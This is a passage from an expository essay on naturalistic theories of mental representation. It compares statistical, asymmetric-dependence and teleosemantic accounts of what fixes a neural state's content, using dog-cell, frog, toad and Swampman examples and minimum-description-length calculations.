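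We can repeat the argument at every link between the retina and the cell. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a network in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that most researchers think represents faces. Whenever a face is in view, certain neurons in the thalamus are also active, and they are closer to the network in the causal chain. If a state represented whatever it best matched statistically, the network would represent activity in the thalamus.

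The inequality applies only to a link that carries all of an object's effect. Sebastián and Artiga overlooked this in *Information and Metacognition*, where they described a visual state that responds to red moving objects and gets its input from two earlier states, one for red and one for movement. They claimed that the later state would match the movement state at least as well as it matched red moving objects. Ryder pointed out in a published comment that if many moving things aren't red, the movement state often occurs without the later one, so the match is poor. But the later state matches the combination of the two earlier states better than it matches the objects, because the objects act through that combination. Sebastián and Artiga accepted the correction.

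The philosopher Rosa Cao, who also commented on the paper, defended statistical theories by pointing to *perceptual invariance*. We can recognise a dog from the front or the side, in sun or shade, so the same high-level state occurs with many different retinal images. Each image is therefore a poor match for that state. An image as rare as the German shepherds in the example would share only 0.048 bits with the cell, even if the cell fired every time it appeared.

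Cao is right about single images, but Sebastián and Artiga answer that the disjunction of all the images should match the state at least as well as dogs do. The data-processing inequality supports them, at least if we count "which image is on the retina" as a candidate. The dog acts on the cell through an image on the retina, so this variable shares at least as much information with the cell as the dog does. To exclude that variable, a theory needs a reason to reject long lists of images as contents, such as a preference for simpler mappings.

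Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, accepts that a neural state probably depends most on the neurons that feed into it, and adds a rule to exclude those neurons as its referent. Under this rule, a state can't refer to anything that a theory of the brain's computations already relates to it. Activity in the primary visual cortex depends strongly on activity in the thalamus, but the brain computes the cortical activity from the thalamic activity, so the thalamus can't be the referent.

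Artiga and Sebastián think this rule is circular, because on a common view computations operate on representations. We would then have to know which states represent something, and what they represent, before we could apply the rule. This objection is weaker if we define computation without mentioning representation. The rule also has a second fault, which doesn't depend on how we define computation. It excludes only causes inside the brain, but patterns of light on their way to the eye also match the cell better than dogs do.

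The rule also removes too much, since some brain states may represent other brain states. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a person consciously experiences red only if they represent their own visual state. These theories may be false, but Sebastián and Artiga point out that a definition of representation shouldn't be enough to refute them.

Without the rule, a statistical theory can also assign a content that is too distant. Sebastián and Artiga imagine a state that represents the animal's own red-detecting state and becomes active only when that state is strong. Weak false alarms don't activate it, so it is a better guide to red objects than the red-detecting state is. If the environment also affects it by a second route, it may meet both of Usher's conditions for representing red objects. Cao answers that if red objects predict a state best, we need some independent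 reason to say that it represents a brain state. Sebastián and Artiga simply assume that it does.

Rupert could say that outlines and retinal images are not natural kinds and so can't be contents. But his definition of a natural kind is broad, and Artiga and Sebastián suggest that photons and certain types of neural state would qualify. They would then compete with dogs and faces as contents. Excluding them would leave his theory unable to account for states that do represent photons or neural states. Artiga and Sebastián think that function might pick out the right link in the chain, but they suspect that statistical dependence would then explain little.

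### When contents and representations don't pair off

Human eyes have three types of cone cell, and each type adds up light over a broad range of wavelengths, so different mixtures of light can have exactly the same effect on all three. Colours that match for this reason are called *metamers*. Suppose that two metamers, C₁ and C₂, both activate a state in the visual cortex. The state seems to represent "C₁ or C₂". But surfaces that match in daylight may not match under a lamp, so C₁ and C₂ could activate the state at slightly different rates. If C₁ activates it 81 percent of the time and C₂ 80 percent, the forward condition excludes C₂, and every response to C₂ counts as a mistake.

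Mutual information gives the right answer for the colours. If we replace the bees with C₁ and the droneflies with C₂ and keep all the numbers, "C₁ or C₂" shares 0.396 bits with the state, more than C₁ or C₂ does alone. But we wanted the disjunction only for the colours, and mutual information doesn't distinguish them from the insects because the statistics are the same.

Usher's backward condition causes the opposite difficulty, because it allows only one state to represent a given thing. Suppose one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both track a moving object's path. If the object is on a certain path 90 percent of the time when the visual network indicates that path, and 88 percent of the time when the auditory network does, then under Usher's condition the auditory network doesn't represent the path at all. Artiga and Sebastián point out that some psychologists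 think people perceive and learn better when two senses provide the same information. Researchers should be able to test this hypothesis, but they couldn't if the definition of representation ruled out one of the two representations.

This objection does not apply to every statistical theory. Rupert, Eliasmith and Heemskerk compare the candidate contents of one state and don't require that state to match a content better than other states do. The objection may not even apply fully to Usher. Cao reads Usher's two conditions as separate definitions of two kinds of content, and Sebastián and Artiga concede that this may be what Usher meant. On this reading, the auditory network could still represent the path in the sense that the forward condition defines.

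Rupert anticipated the problem of near ties. On his amended theory, a term refers to several natural kinds when three conditions hold:

- The kinds have equal or roughly equal success rates for the term.
- No other kind has a substantially higher rate.
- There is a substantial gap between these rates and the next ones down.

The amendment handles the metamers, if they count as natural kinds. Artiga and Sebastián object that a state could represent two things even though one triggers it much more reliably, and that a state triggered by two things at roughly equal rates doesn't always represent both. The amended theory implies that the predator's state means "bee or dronefly", so avoiding a dronefly is never a mistake. We can't tell from the rates whether a state has two contents or has one content and is often wrong.

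### Could another formula do better?

Roche and Sober examined a large class of theories on which a state's content depends only on its possible causes and on probabilities. Besides their disjunction test, they set a distality test. To pass it, a theory must select "dog" over both a nearer cause, such as the retinal outline, and a more distant one, such as the owner opening the gate. It must do this on at least one assignment of probabilities in which each cause makes the later events more likely and screens off the earlier causes. They call passing both tests the *hard problem*.

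They started with the seven simple rules in the table.

| The content is whatever ... | Disjunction test | Distality test |
|---|---|---|
| is certain given the firing | fails | fails |
| makes the firing certain | passes | fails |
| makes the firing more probable | passes | fails |
| is most probable given the firing | fails | passes |
| makes the firing most probable | passes | fails |
| gains most probability from the firing | passes | fails |
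| adds most probability to the firing | passes | fails |

Rupert's theory is close to the fifth rule, apart from its restriction to natural kinds. Roche and Sober prove that this rule must fail the distality test, using a formula that follows from screening off:

P(firing | dog) − P(firing) = [P(firing | outline) − P(firing)] × [P(outline | dog) − P(outline)] / [1 − P(outline)]

In the example, the outline raises the probability of firing by 0.664, from 0.2 to 0.864. Multiplying this increase by the remaining factor, (0.925 − 0.22) / 0.78 or about 0.904, shows that the dog raises the probability by only 0.600. The factor is below 1 unless dogs always cast an outline, in which case the dog and the outline raise the probability equally.

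Only the fourth rule passes the distality test. Roche and Sober assign probabilities so that, when the cell fires, the intended content is present with probability 0.676, the more distant cause with 0.637 and the nearer cause with 0.632. The cell sometimes fires without the nearer cause, and the intended content, which is more common, is often present then by chance, which is hardly a good reason to say that the cell represents it.

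Roche and Sober also considered combinations of the seven rules. There are 120 ways to choose two or more of them, and each choice gives two theories. On one, a content has to satisfy all the chosen rules, and on the other it has to satisfy at least one. None of these 240 theories solves the hard problem. Roche and Sober then tried a theory based on mutual information, which passes the disjunction test but fails the distality test.

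They did find one formula that passes both, which ranks each candidate X by

P(X | firing)² − P(X)²

On the assignment just described, the intended content scores about 0.39 and the nearer cause about 0.38. But Roche and Sober see no reason to square the probabilities, and the formula fails a slightly harder disjunction test in which dogs and foxes both make the firing more likely. Let d and f be the probabilities of a dog and a fox, and d′ and f′ the same probabilities given the firing, which are higher. The score for "dog or fox" is

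(d′ + f′)² − (d + f)² = (d′² − d²) + (f′² − f²) + 2(d′f′ − df)

The first term on the right is the score for "dog" and the other two are positive, so the disjunction always wins.

Because both tests are lenient, failing them is strong evidence against a theory. Roche and Sober still don't think the whole approach is hopeless, because they have not examined every possible formula. Their results also don't cover theories that limit the candidates using something besides causes and probabilities, as Heemskerk's does with a subsystem's function.

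### Ranking laws instead of frequencies

Jerry Fodor's theory of *asymmetric dependence* does not use frequencies at all. It compares the laws that connect different things to a state and looks for the law that the others depend on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a state means "dog" if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that dogs cause the state.
- If anything other than a dog causes the state, it does so only because dogs do, and dogs don't cause the state because it does.
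- This dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of how the links came about.

The conditions are sufficient for having a content, but Fodor doesn't claim they are necessary. *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy* (Aydede 1997) discusses a version in which things other than dogs must also sometimes cause the state.

On Fodor's account, foxes cause the dog state only because the animal mistakes them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing the state, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still cause it. The state therefore means "dog", even if most of its causes are foxes. It doesn't mean "dog or fox" either, because its link with dogs-or-foxes depends on its link with dogs.

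The third condition addresses cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". The condition also makes the theory harder to apply to mimics. Droneflies activate the predator's state because they evolved to look like bees, but that dependence is historical. At present, if either insect came to look different, the other would still activate the state. If the predator stopped responding to their shared appearance, neither would activate it.

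Another question is why the fox link should depend on the dog link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common objection to the obvious answer, that the state means "dog" and the animal mistakes the fox for a dog. The objection is that this answer uses the meaning the theory is supposed to explain. If we describe the state only as a chemical event in the brain, it is hard to see why foxes could cause it only because dogs can. Microelectrodes could certainly cause it whether or not dogs can, so the second condition may rarely hold for real brain states.

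Fodor himself discusses the difficulty with sensory projections, the patterns that objects produce in the senses. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs cause the state through just one retinal pattern. If the pattern stopped causing the state, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing the state while the pattern would still cause it. The link between dogs and the state therefore depends on the link between the pattern and the state, and not the other way round, so the state means the pattern.

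Real dogs produce many patterns of sight and sound. If one pattern stopped causing the state, dogs could still cause it through the others, so the dog link doesn't depend on any single pattern. But the pattern links don't depend on the dog link either, since they would all survive a change in how dogs look and sound. There is then no link that all the others depend on, so the theory gives the state no content. Perceptual invariance helps dogs compete with single images on statistical theories, but on this theory it only changes the result from the wrong content to no content.

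The minerals jadeite and nephrite are both called "jade", and nobody could once tell them apart. A person in this situation responds to both for the same reason, so neither link can break without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the second condition then excludes "jadeite", "nephrite" and "jade", because all three links depend on each other.

Aydede considers two ways Fodor tried to get a single content in such cases. In the example, one isolated community has water and another has a different liquid, XYZ, that nobody can yet distinguish from water. Fodor's first answer is that XYZ doesn't count for someone who could never reach it in a lifetime. Aydede doubts that there is a principled way to decide what someone could never reach. A taboo might stop people from using the only mountain pass, or their descendants might be able to make the journey twenty generations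 later. The answer also fits badly with Fodor's view that a thought can be about unicorns because of what unicorns would cause if they existed.

Fodor's second answer is that people intend "water" to apply to a single kind of stuff, so they would stop applying it to XYZ if they learned to tell the two apart. But a theory of content can't appeal to intentions. Fodor suggests that an internal symbol's content depends on what it would track if the person could distinguish the liquids. Aydede replies that learning to distinguish them would change the person's dispositions, and Fodor's third condition concerns the dispositions the person has now. The person currently responds to both liquids in the same way, so Aydede concludes that the symbol means "water or XYZ" in both communities, and thinks we should perhaps accept this. An account on which the symbols differ in meaning has to appeal to something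 other than present dispositions, such as which liquid each community has been drinking.

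## Using function to narrow the content

According to *teleosemantic* theories, a state's content depends at least partly on functions, either the state's own or those of the systems that produce and use it. Most teleosemantic theorists explain functions by what selection favoured in the past, and this history can distinguish the two communities' symbols for water and XYZ where present dispositions could not.

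### How a function makes room for error

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that animals with hearts that pumped well left more offspring because of the pumping, which is why animals have hearts today. The noise made no difference, since silent hearts would have worked just as well. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, uses Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* hearts that thump and selection *for* pumping. A thing's *selected function* is what there was selection for.

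On an earlier analysis by the philosopher Larry Wright, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This analysis doesn't require selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample that Wright accepted. A man grips a pole, and an electric current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and continues because it does, but carrying current is not its function. Most later theorists require a process of selection. This process can be learning, which keeps some behaviours and drops others because of their effects, and some people would also count the training of a neural network. Functions can also be lost, as an emu's wings have lost the function of flight, so some theorists count only recent selection.

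A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function comes from what ancestral hearts did. Teleosemantic theorists explain error in the same way. If a state has the function of occurring when a dog is present, and a fox sets it off, the state has failed to do what selection favoured it for. This standard meets the naturalist constraint because it depends only on which past effects explain why the state exists.

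A state's function can also determine which of two things it represents when it tracks both equally well. A thermometer's column rises when its glass bulb gets warmer, but also when pressure squeezes the bulb. Oceanographers once used thermometers with exposed bulbs, whose readings rose by about 0.01 degrees for every metre of depth. At 1,000 metres, in water at 4 degrees, such a thermometer reads about 14. If the column's function is to indicate temperature, it is wrong by 10 degrees. But the oceanographers lowered it beside a thermometer with a protected bulb, which read 4, and worked out the depth from the difference. The exposed column then has the function of indicating pressure, and its reading is correct. The column correlates with temperature and pressure in the same way whichever function it has.

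A thermometer has its function because people gave it one, so its content is derived from their intentions. Selection is supposed to give internal states functions without anyone intending it.

Usher's danger state shows what selection adds to the statistics. It was active on 20 of 100 occasions, including the only two with a predator, and informational fit could not distinguish this from the dog cell's response to German shepherds. Suppose that every escape costs the animal 1 unit of energy and that escaping from a real predator is worth 50. Over the 100 occasions, the danger state brings the animal

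2 × 50 − 20 × 1 = 80 units

A more cautious state, active only for one of the two predators, would bring 50 − 1 = 49 units. The cautious state carries more information about predators (0.061 bits compared with 0.048), but selection favours the jumpy one. The jumpy state brings benefits only when a predator is present, so its function concerns predators, and its other 18 activations are false alarms. The dog cell has no similar functional link to German shepherds, unless responding to that breed brought some special benefit.

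Papineau (2016) makes the same point about sperm in *Teleosemantics*. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function.

False beliefs can lead to success in other ways. A thirsty monkey that sets off for a dried-up stream might come across a pool on the way. Papineau replies that the monkey's belief had the function of fitting its behaviour to water in the stream, and didn't perform that function. Flattering beliefs about one's own social standing are harder to explain, because they might be useful precisely when they are false, by keeping people enterprising. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions, just as large earlobes can help with both hearing and body temperature. Only the function of guiding actions towards current goals fixes the belief's content. This is reasonable, but it means a theorist has to say which of a state's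 functions matter to its content.

### Five ways to get from function to content

We can treat each theory as a procedure that takes facts about a state and returns a content. The standard test case is the internal signal that makes Fodor's frog snap at small, dark, moving things.

Ruth Millikan starts with the system that uses the state, which she calls its *consumer*. Her procedure has three steps:

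1. Find out what the consumer did that led selection to preserve it.
2. Look at the past occasions on which it did this in the normal way.
3. Find the mapping between the states and the world that helps to explain those successes.

The content of a state is whatever this mapping pairs it with. The frog's consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that produce the snap, and selection preserved them because they fed the frog. They succeeded when the signal occurred at the same time and place as food, so the signal means that there is frog food here now. The content isn't "retinal image", because retinal images don't feed frogs. The signal doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough for selection to preserve the mechanisms.

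The same procedure applies to signals between animals. In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga gives the example of meerkats, which have different alarm calls for mammalian predators, snakes and birds. The caller has the function of giving each call when the matching kind of predator is near, and the listeners have the function of responding to each call in a particular way. The content of each call is whatever explains why the response to it helped meerkats survive.

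Critics of Millikan point out that the frog's meals depended on oxygen and gravity as well as food, but a defender can exclude these because they are present whether or not the signal occurs. A harder objection is that an infected fly or a nearby crow would have cancelled the benefit, so the content might be "uninfected food with no crow about". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies that the signal could have this content only if the frog's visual system had access to a pattern of stimulation that carried information about infections and crows, and that no such pattern exists. But if most flies are healthy, a small moving dot makes healthy food more likely, just as it makes food more likely.

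Papineau also starts with the consumer. Suppose it responds to a state with behaviour B and has the purpose of achieving an end E. The state's content is then the condition that ensures B will bring about E. But E could be catching an insect, swallowing it, digesting it or eventually reproducing, since snapping leads to all of these.

To choose between possible contents, Papineau uses the idea of a *specific function*, which is the most immediate effect a component is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where it appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. It also helps to circulate oxygen, but if oxygen doesn't circulate, the fault may lie with the lungs. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the frog can't swallow. The signal therefore means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction.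 Papineau had earlier thought that the content was indeterminate.

In animals with desires, the relevant end is satisfying a desire. If someone goes to the fridge because they want food, the belief they act on is true if there is food in the fridge. Frogs don't seem to have desires in this sense, because separate channels of visual information control how they catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats.

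Karen Neander holds that a state's content depends on what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. The frog's visual system responds to an object's size, darkness and movement but not to its nutritional value. Selection could not have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had, so the signal means "small, dark, moving thing". When a frog snaps at a dark pellet, then, its visual system has not made an error. However, frogs with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, and the signals that lead them to do so are false.

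The frog's visual system also has the function of responding to patterns of light, because it responds to objects by responding to those patterns. Neander excludes the patterns by adding a rule that a nearer cause is not the content if selection favoured responding to it as a means of responding to a more distant one, and not the other way round. By the same rule, the content would be dogs rather than their outlines on the retina, a result that could not be reached from the statistics alone. Some critics doubt that the rule is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory, and others argue that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including smell.

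On Dretske's later theory, a state's content is what it has the function of *indicating*. A state still indicates something when, under suitable conditions, it makes that thing certain. In his 1988 version, an indicator gets this function when learning recruits it to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Suppose a bird has a state that indicates ripe berries, and pecking is rewarded only when the berries are ripe. Once learning connects the state with pecking, the state has the function of indicating ripe berries. If an unripe berry later triggers the state in odd light, the state is false.

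The frog's signal has no such function if snapping is innate, because learning did not recruit it. Dretske seems to have allowed that innate states can have some content, but not the kind that explains behaviour.

Dretske had introduced learning in 1986 because of certain marine bacteria. These contain tiny magnets, which guide them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment without oxygen. A bar magnet can draw them upwards to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north, and the history of selection seems to fit both. Dretske suggested that if an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearer causes for its state to indicate instead. Philosophers disagree about whether this solves the distality problem.

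Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts with a task the system performs. The task's outcome must be *robust*, meaning the system produces it from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. In the central cases, natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival must also have *stabilised* it. Shea then looks for the relation between internal states and the world that directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. This relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside, as in a map.

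Shea counts a correlation only if it holds for a single reason. Suppose a certain shade of green indicates harmful bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, an unrelated toxin in leaves. Someone who got ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by accident, because the correlation they learned about does not extend to leaves.

If the frog catches prey robustly enough, Shea's procedure seems to give the signal the content "food". The signal's correlation with food directly explains how snapping feeds the frog, while its correlation with small, dark, moving things explains this only because such things are often food. The procedure does not need a separate consumer, which makes it easier to apply to brains with many interconnected parts.

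| Theory | What fixes the content | Content of the frog's signal | Is it false when a pellet causes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | what normally had to hold for the consumer to succeed | frog food | yes |
| Papineau | what ensures that the behaviour achieves the system's specific function | flying insect | yes |
| Neander | what the visual system has the function of responding to | small, dark, moving thing | no |
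| Dretske (1988) | what the state indicated when learning recruited it | none that explains the snap, if snapping is innate | no |
| Shea | the relation that directly explains success at a stabilised task | probably food | yes |

Most of the disagreement is about whether to look at what causes a state or at what the state is for. The philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrated this with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives one kimu a state that red things cause and that makes it approach them. Every dawn it climbs a hill to see the red sunrise and so avoids predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley. The mutation spreads only for this reason. Neander's procedure gives the state the content "red", while Millikan's gives it something like "free of snorf". Pietroski finds Millikan's answer implausible, since a kimu will walk up to a red flag even when it is surrounded by snorf.

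Papineau replies that we may be imagining more than the story contains. If the kimu used the state for many purposes, such as finding apples, then the condition that made all those behaviours succeed might well be redness. If the state only sends them away from snorf, saying that it represents safety is less strange. This reply is persuasive for very simple creatures, and it suggests that a state's content depends on how many different things an animal uses it for.

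### Causation or covariation

Neander and Dretske both combine information with function. Heemskerk also combines them, but he uses function to narrow the candidates and information to choose among them. On Neander's and Dretske's theories, a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, so everything depends on what carrying information means. For Neander, one event carries information about another if the other caused it. Collier proposes a weaker definition, on which r's being G carries information about s's being F if and only if

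P(s is F | r is G) ≠ P(s is F)

A fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also produces a storm, but the storm does not move the needle. The needle therefore carries information about the storm on Collier's definition but not on Neander's.

Collier applies both definitions to T5.2 cells in the toad's brain. These cells respond best to long objects moving lengthwise and to small moving squares. When they fire, the toad tries to catch the object. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* tastes bad to toads and doesn't count as prey, but it has the right shape and also makes the cells fire. The cells respond to the shape whether or not the object is prey, so on Neander's theory their content is only "wormlike thing".

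Collier's theory assigns both "wormlike thing" and "prey" as contents, because selection favoured cells that fired when prey was present, and they did this by firing at wormlike things. Collier argues that we need both contents. "Wormlike thing" explains how the visual circuit processes its input, while "prey" explains why the toad attacks. A state with both contents is partly wrong about a red earthworm, which is wormlike but isn't prey.

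This argument does not refute Neander, who could explain the attack by adding that most wormlike things near toads are prey, without making this fact part of the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a stronger argument for covariation. According to the philosopher Todd Ganson, we judge distance partly from visual cues that are correlated with distance but not causally connected to it. If so, Neander's theory has trouble explaining how we see distance at all, which is a more serious fault than leaving prey out of the content of a toad's vision.

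Covariation also raises a problem, because the cells covary with patterns of light as well as with prey. Collier excludes the patterns by treating them as channel conditions, which pass information along without adding anything relevant. But, as with Dretske's original theory, this requires saying what is relevant without first assuming the content. Collier argues that selection determines what is relevant, but admits that the details still need work.

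Another worry is that colour vision may have evolved to help our ancestors find ripe fruit, yet people who see red don't seem to represent ripe fruit. Collier answers that the reasons for giving the toad's cells two contents do not apply to human perception. Papineau's point about the kimu supports this answer, since people use colour for far more than finding fruit.

### Whether selection is too blunt

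Fodor's objection to all these theories was that selection cannot distinguish properties that always occur together. The distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* answers part of it. Suppose that all the wormlike things in the toads' past were brown. The cells then fired whenever something brown and wormlike went by, but if the worms had been grey, the cells would still have fired and the toads would still have eaten. So there was selection *of* cells that fired at brown things, but no selection *for* firing at brown things.

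This reply rules out only the properties that made no difference, and several did make a difference. The frog's signal depended on an object's size, darkness and movement, and the frog's survival depended on the object being food. Both kinds of property affected selection, so more than one candidate for the signal's content remains, and philosophers have proposed various ways of choosing between them.

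Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection can give a state the job of guiding behaviour, but they deny that this makes the state true or false. They argue that adding a function to a correlation gives us something that works or doesn't work. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that Millikan doesn't build content from correlations. A correlation holds between types, such as bee dances and nectar sites in general, whereas the function of the bees that watch a dance requires that particular dance to correspond to a particular site. If the nectar is somewhere else, the correspondence fails, and Mann and Pain see no reason not to call the dance false. A critic who thinks truth requires more would have to say what is missing.

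In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) objects that functions of this kind presuppose organised use. Wu grants that natural selection does not presuppose representation. But a state can have the right kind of function only if a system already uses it to guide behaviour, and Wu thinks the origin of this organised use is part of what we need to explain.

The kimu example suggests a reply to Wu's question. After the mutation, red things cause a state in one kimu, and that state makes it climb. We can describe this causally, without mentioning content. The climb saves the kimu from the snorf, its descendants inherit the mechanism, and after enough generations the state has a function. The state was used before it had a function, but it did not have to be a representation to be used. The example does not explain how any creature came to have more sophisticated states,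 such as those that people combine and reason with, so Wu's question remains open for them.

### A duplicate with no past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident and forming Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of him. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so its parts have no selected functions. On standard teleosemantic theories, it therefore has no beliefs, desires or perceptions, which most people find hard to accept.

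Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is wrong. In 1700 people could easily have imagined water that wasn't H₂O, although there could be no such thing. In the same way, we can imagine a Swampman with thoughts only because we don't yet know what thoughts are. Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but argues that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in the actual world, where there are no such duplicates. Critics answer that if representation is possible without selection, it can hardly consist in having been favoured by selection.

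Consciousness makes Swampman a harder case for the standard theories. Many philosophers think that a person's conscious experience depends only on their present physical state. If so, it could look to Swampman as if there were something red in front of it, and that experience seems to have content. Defenders of these theories must deny either that experience depends only on present physical state or that it involves content, and both denials are controversial.

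Another response is to use functions that don't depend on history. Only a minority of teleosemantic theorists do this (*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* is a recent discussion). One of them, Bence Nanay, holds roughly that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Shea objects that almost any effect would contribute to fitness in some circumstances, and that we need history to say which circumstances matter.

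Heemskerk instead uses Robert Cummins's idea of function. The *Cummins function* of a part is what it contributes to a complex capacity of the whole system. Whatever its past, a heart has the function of pumping because pumping is how it contributes to circulation. Swampman's heart would therefore have this function from the start, and his brain could have content from the start too.

Defenders of selected functions object that a heart unable to pump contributes nothing to circulation, so on Cummins's account it seems to have no function that it fails to perform. Heemskerk argues that misrepresentation is still possible. On maxMI, even the best match among the candidates is rarely perfect, so a healthy cell can respond when its content doesn't hold.

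A greater difficulty is that a part contributes to many capacities. A heart's thumping, for example, contributes to the body's capacity to reveal heart disease to a doctor with a stethoscope. If thumping is not a function of the heart, something other than the analyst's interests has to rule that capacity out.

Shea's theory falls between these positions because it relies on history, but that history can be short. If a parent smiles when a child claps, the child learns to clap at suitable times, and making the parent smile becomes a stabilised outcome, regardless of evolutionary history. A swamp creature would have no content at first but would gain it gradually as feedback shaped its behaviour or its actions kept it alive. Shea contrasts this with standard theories, on which a creature without ancestors would never represent anything, however long it lived. The contrast is smaller for Papineau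 and Dretske, who also let learning confer functions.

Shea accepts that Swampman represents nothing at the moment it appears. He thinks this is right, because Swampman has no successes or failures yet for content to explain. But he sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, and people find Swampman's apparent thoughts about philosophy the hardest to deny.

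## Preferring the simpler mapping

The candidate contents compared in statistical and functional theories usually have short names, such as "dog", "prey" and "retinal image". Many more candidates have no name, and some of them fit a state better than any named one. Excluding them requires a reason, and a common suggestion is to prefer simpler mappings.

### A mapping with no mistakes

On the 100 occasions in the dog example, the cell missed 4 of the 20 dogs and fired 4 times with no dog present. Suppose we number the occasions and map firing onto this content: "either a dog is present and this is not occasion 9, 33, 51 or 78, or this is occasion 14, 26, 60 or 95". If the first four numbers are the missed dogs and the last four are the firings with no dog, this condition holds exactly when the cell fires. It shares 0.722 bits with the cell, which is the cell's whole entropy, so no other content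 could fit better. The cell has also never made a mistake under this mapping.

Philosophers call such mappings *gerrymandered*. An appeal to function excludes many of them, because nothing about occasion 14 helped the animal. But the content "dog until the year 2100, and cat after that" has held on exactly the same past occasions as "dog", so it fits the history of selection equally well. A teleosemantic theorist would answer that dogs explain the past successes and the date doesn't. This seems right, but it assumes that the shorter description gives the better explanation.

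Similar arguments about computation are well known. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, if we allow any mapping, every ordinary physical object goes through the steps of every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. For example, we can map a rock onto a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock is always warming, cooling or wearing away, so over four seconds it passes through four different physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we map r₁ and r₃ onto A, and r₂ and r₄ onto B, the rock goes through the sequence A, B, A, B. In 1992 John Searle similarly argued that a wall runs a word-processing program under a suitable mapping. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues note in *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) that some people even claim every physical event is a computation.

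One reply is that a real computer would have done something different if its inputs had been different. But an object that only stores its inputs in order can pass this test. From the stored inputs, we can work out which state any machine would be in after receiving them, and map the object's state onto that one. The mapping stays correct whatever inputs arrive. But it has to include all the machine's rules, so the mapping does the computing, not the object.

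In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) restates another of Putnam's arguments, that any consistent theory is true on countless interpretations as long as the world contains enough things. Williams (2011) describes one way to construct such interpretations in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*. Suppose we pair each puffin with a small furry creature orbiting Alpha Centauri, then take "that puffin" to refer to the creature and "is white" to apply to anything whose partner is white. "That puffin is white" is still true in the same circumstances as before, although it is now about the creature.

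### Counting the bits

The remedy is to charge for the length of the mapping. We choose the mapping that minimises

length of the mapping + length of what it leaves unexplained

with both lengths in bits. The second term is the number of bits we need to say what the cell did on each occasion, once we know the mapping and what was present. Statisticians use a rule of this kind, the *minimum description length* principle, to choose between models of data. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe related work on separating the structure in data from the randomness.

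Without any mapping, the cell's 100 responses take 72.2 bits to describe. "Dog" leaves an average of 0.374 bits per occasion, or 37.4 bits in all. We could try to eliminate these by naming the 8 exceptions. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 dogs out of 20, and 1,581,580 ways to choose 4 of the other 80 occasions, so naming them costs

log₂ 4,845 + log₂ 1,581,580 = 12.2 + 20.6 = 32.8 bits

We also have to say how many exceptions of each kind there are. The number could be anything from 0 to 20 for the dogs and from 0 to 80 for the other occasions, so stating both takes log₂ 21 + log₂ 81, or 10.7 bits. The list therefore takes about 43.6 bits and saves only 37.4.

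This comparison slightly favours "dog", because we get 37.4 bits only by assuming that we already know how often the cell fires with and without a dog. If we have to state the exact number of exceptions in both cases, each description takes 43.6 bits, so the list still has no advantage.

We also need to set the number of bits for each word in the mapping. Suppose the language has 256 words, so that each word takes 8 bits. "Dog" then takes 8 bits and "dog or fox" takes 24. The table uses the version of the example with four foxes, two of which set off the cell, where "dog or fox" fitted better than "dog". The last column assumes that the proportions stay the same over 1,000 occasions.

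| Mapping for firing | Length (bits) | Left unexplained | Total for 100 occasions | Total for 1,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 722 |
| dog | 8 | 37.4 | 45.4 | 382 |
| dog or fox | 24 | 32.8 | 56.8 | 352 |
| dog, with a list of exceptions | 51.6 | 0 | 51.6 | 391 |

With 100 occasions, the rule selects "dog", which mutual information alone did not, and with 1,000 it selects "dog or fox". It doesn't select the list of exceptions in either case, because that list gets longer as the number of occasions grows. It always selects "dog" over "dog until the year 2100, and cat after that", because the two fit equally well so far and the second takes longer to write.

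### Lewis on eligible contents

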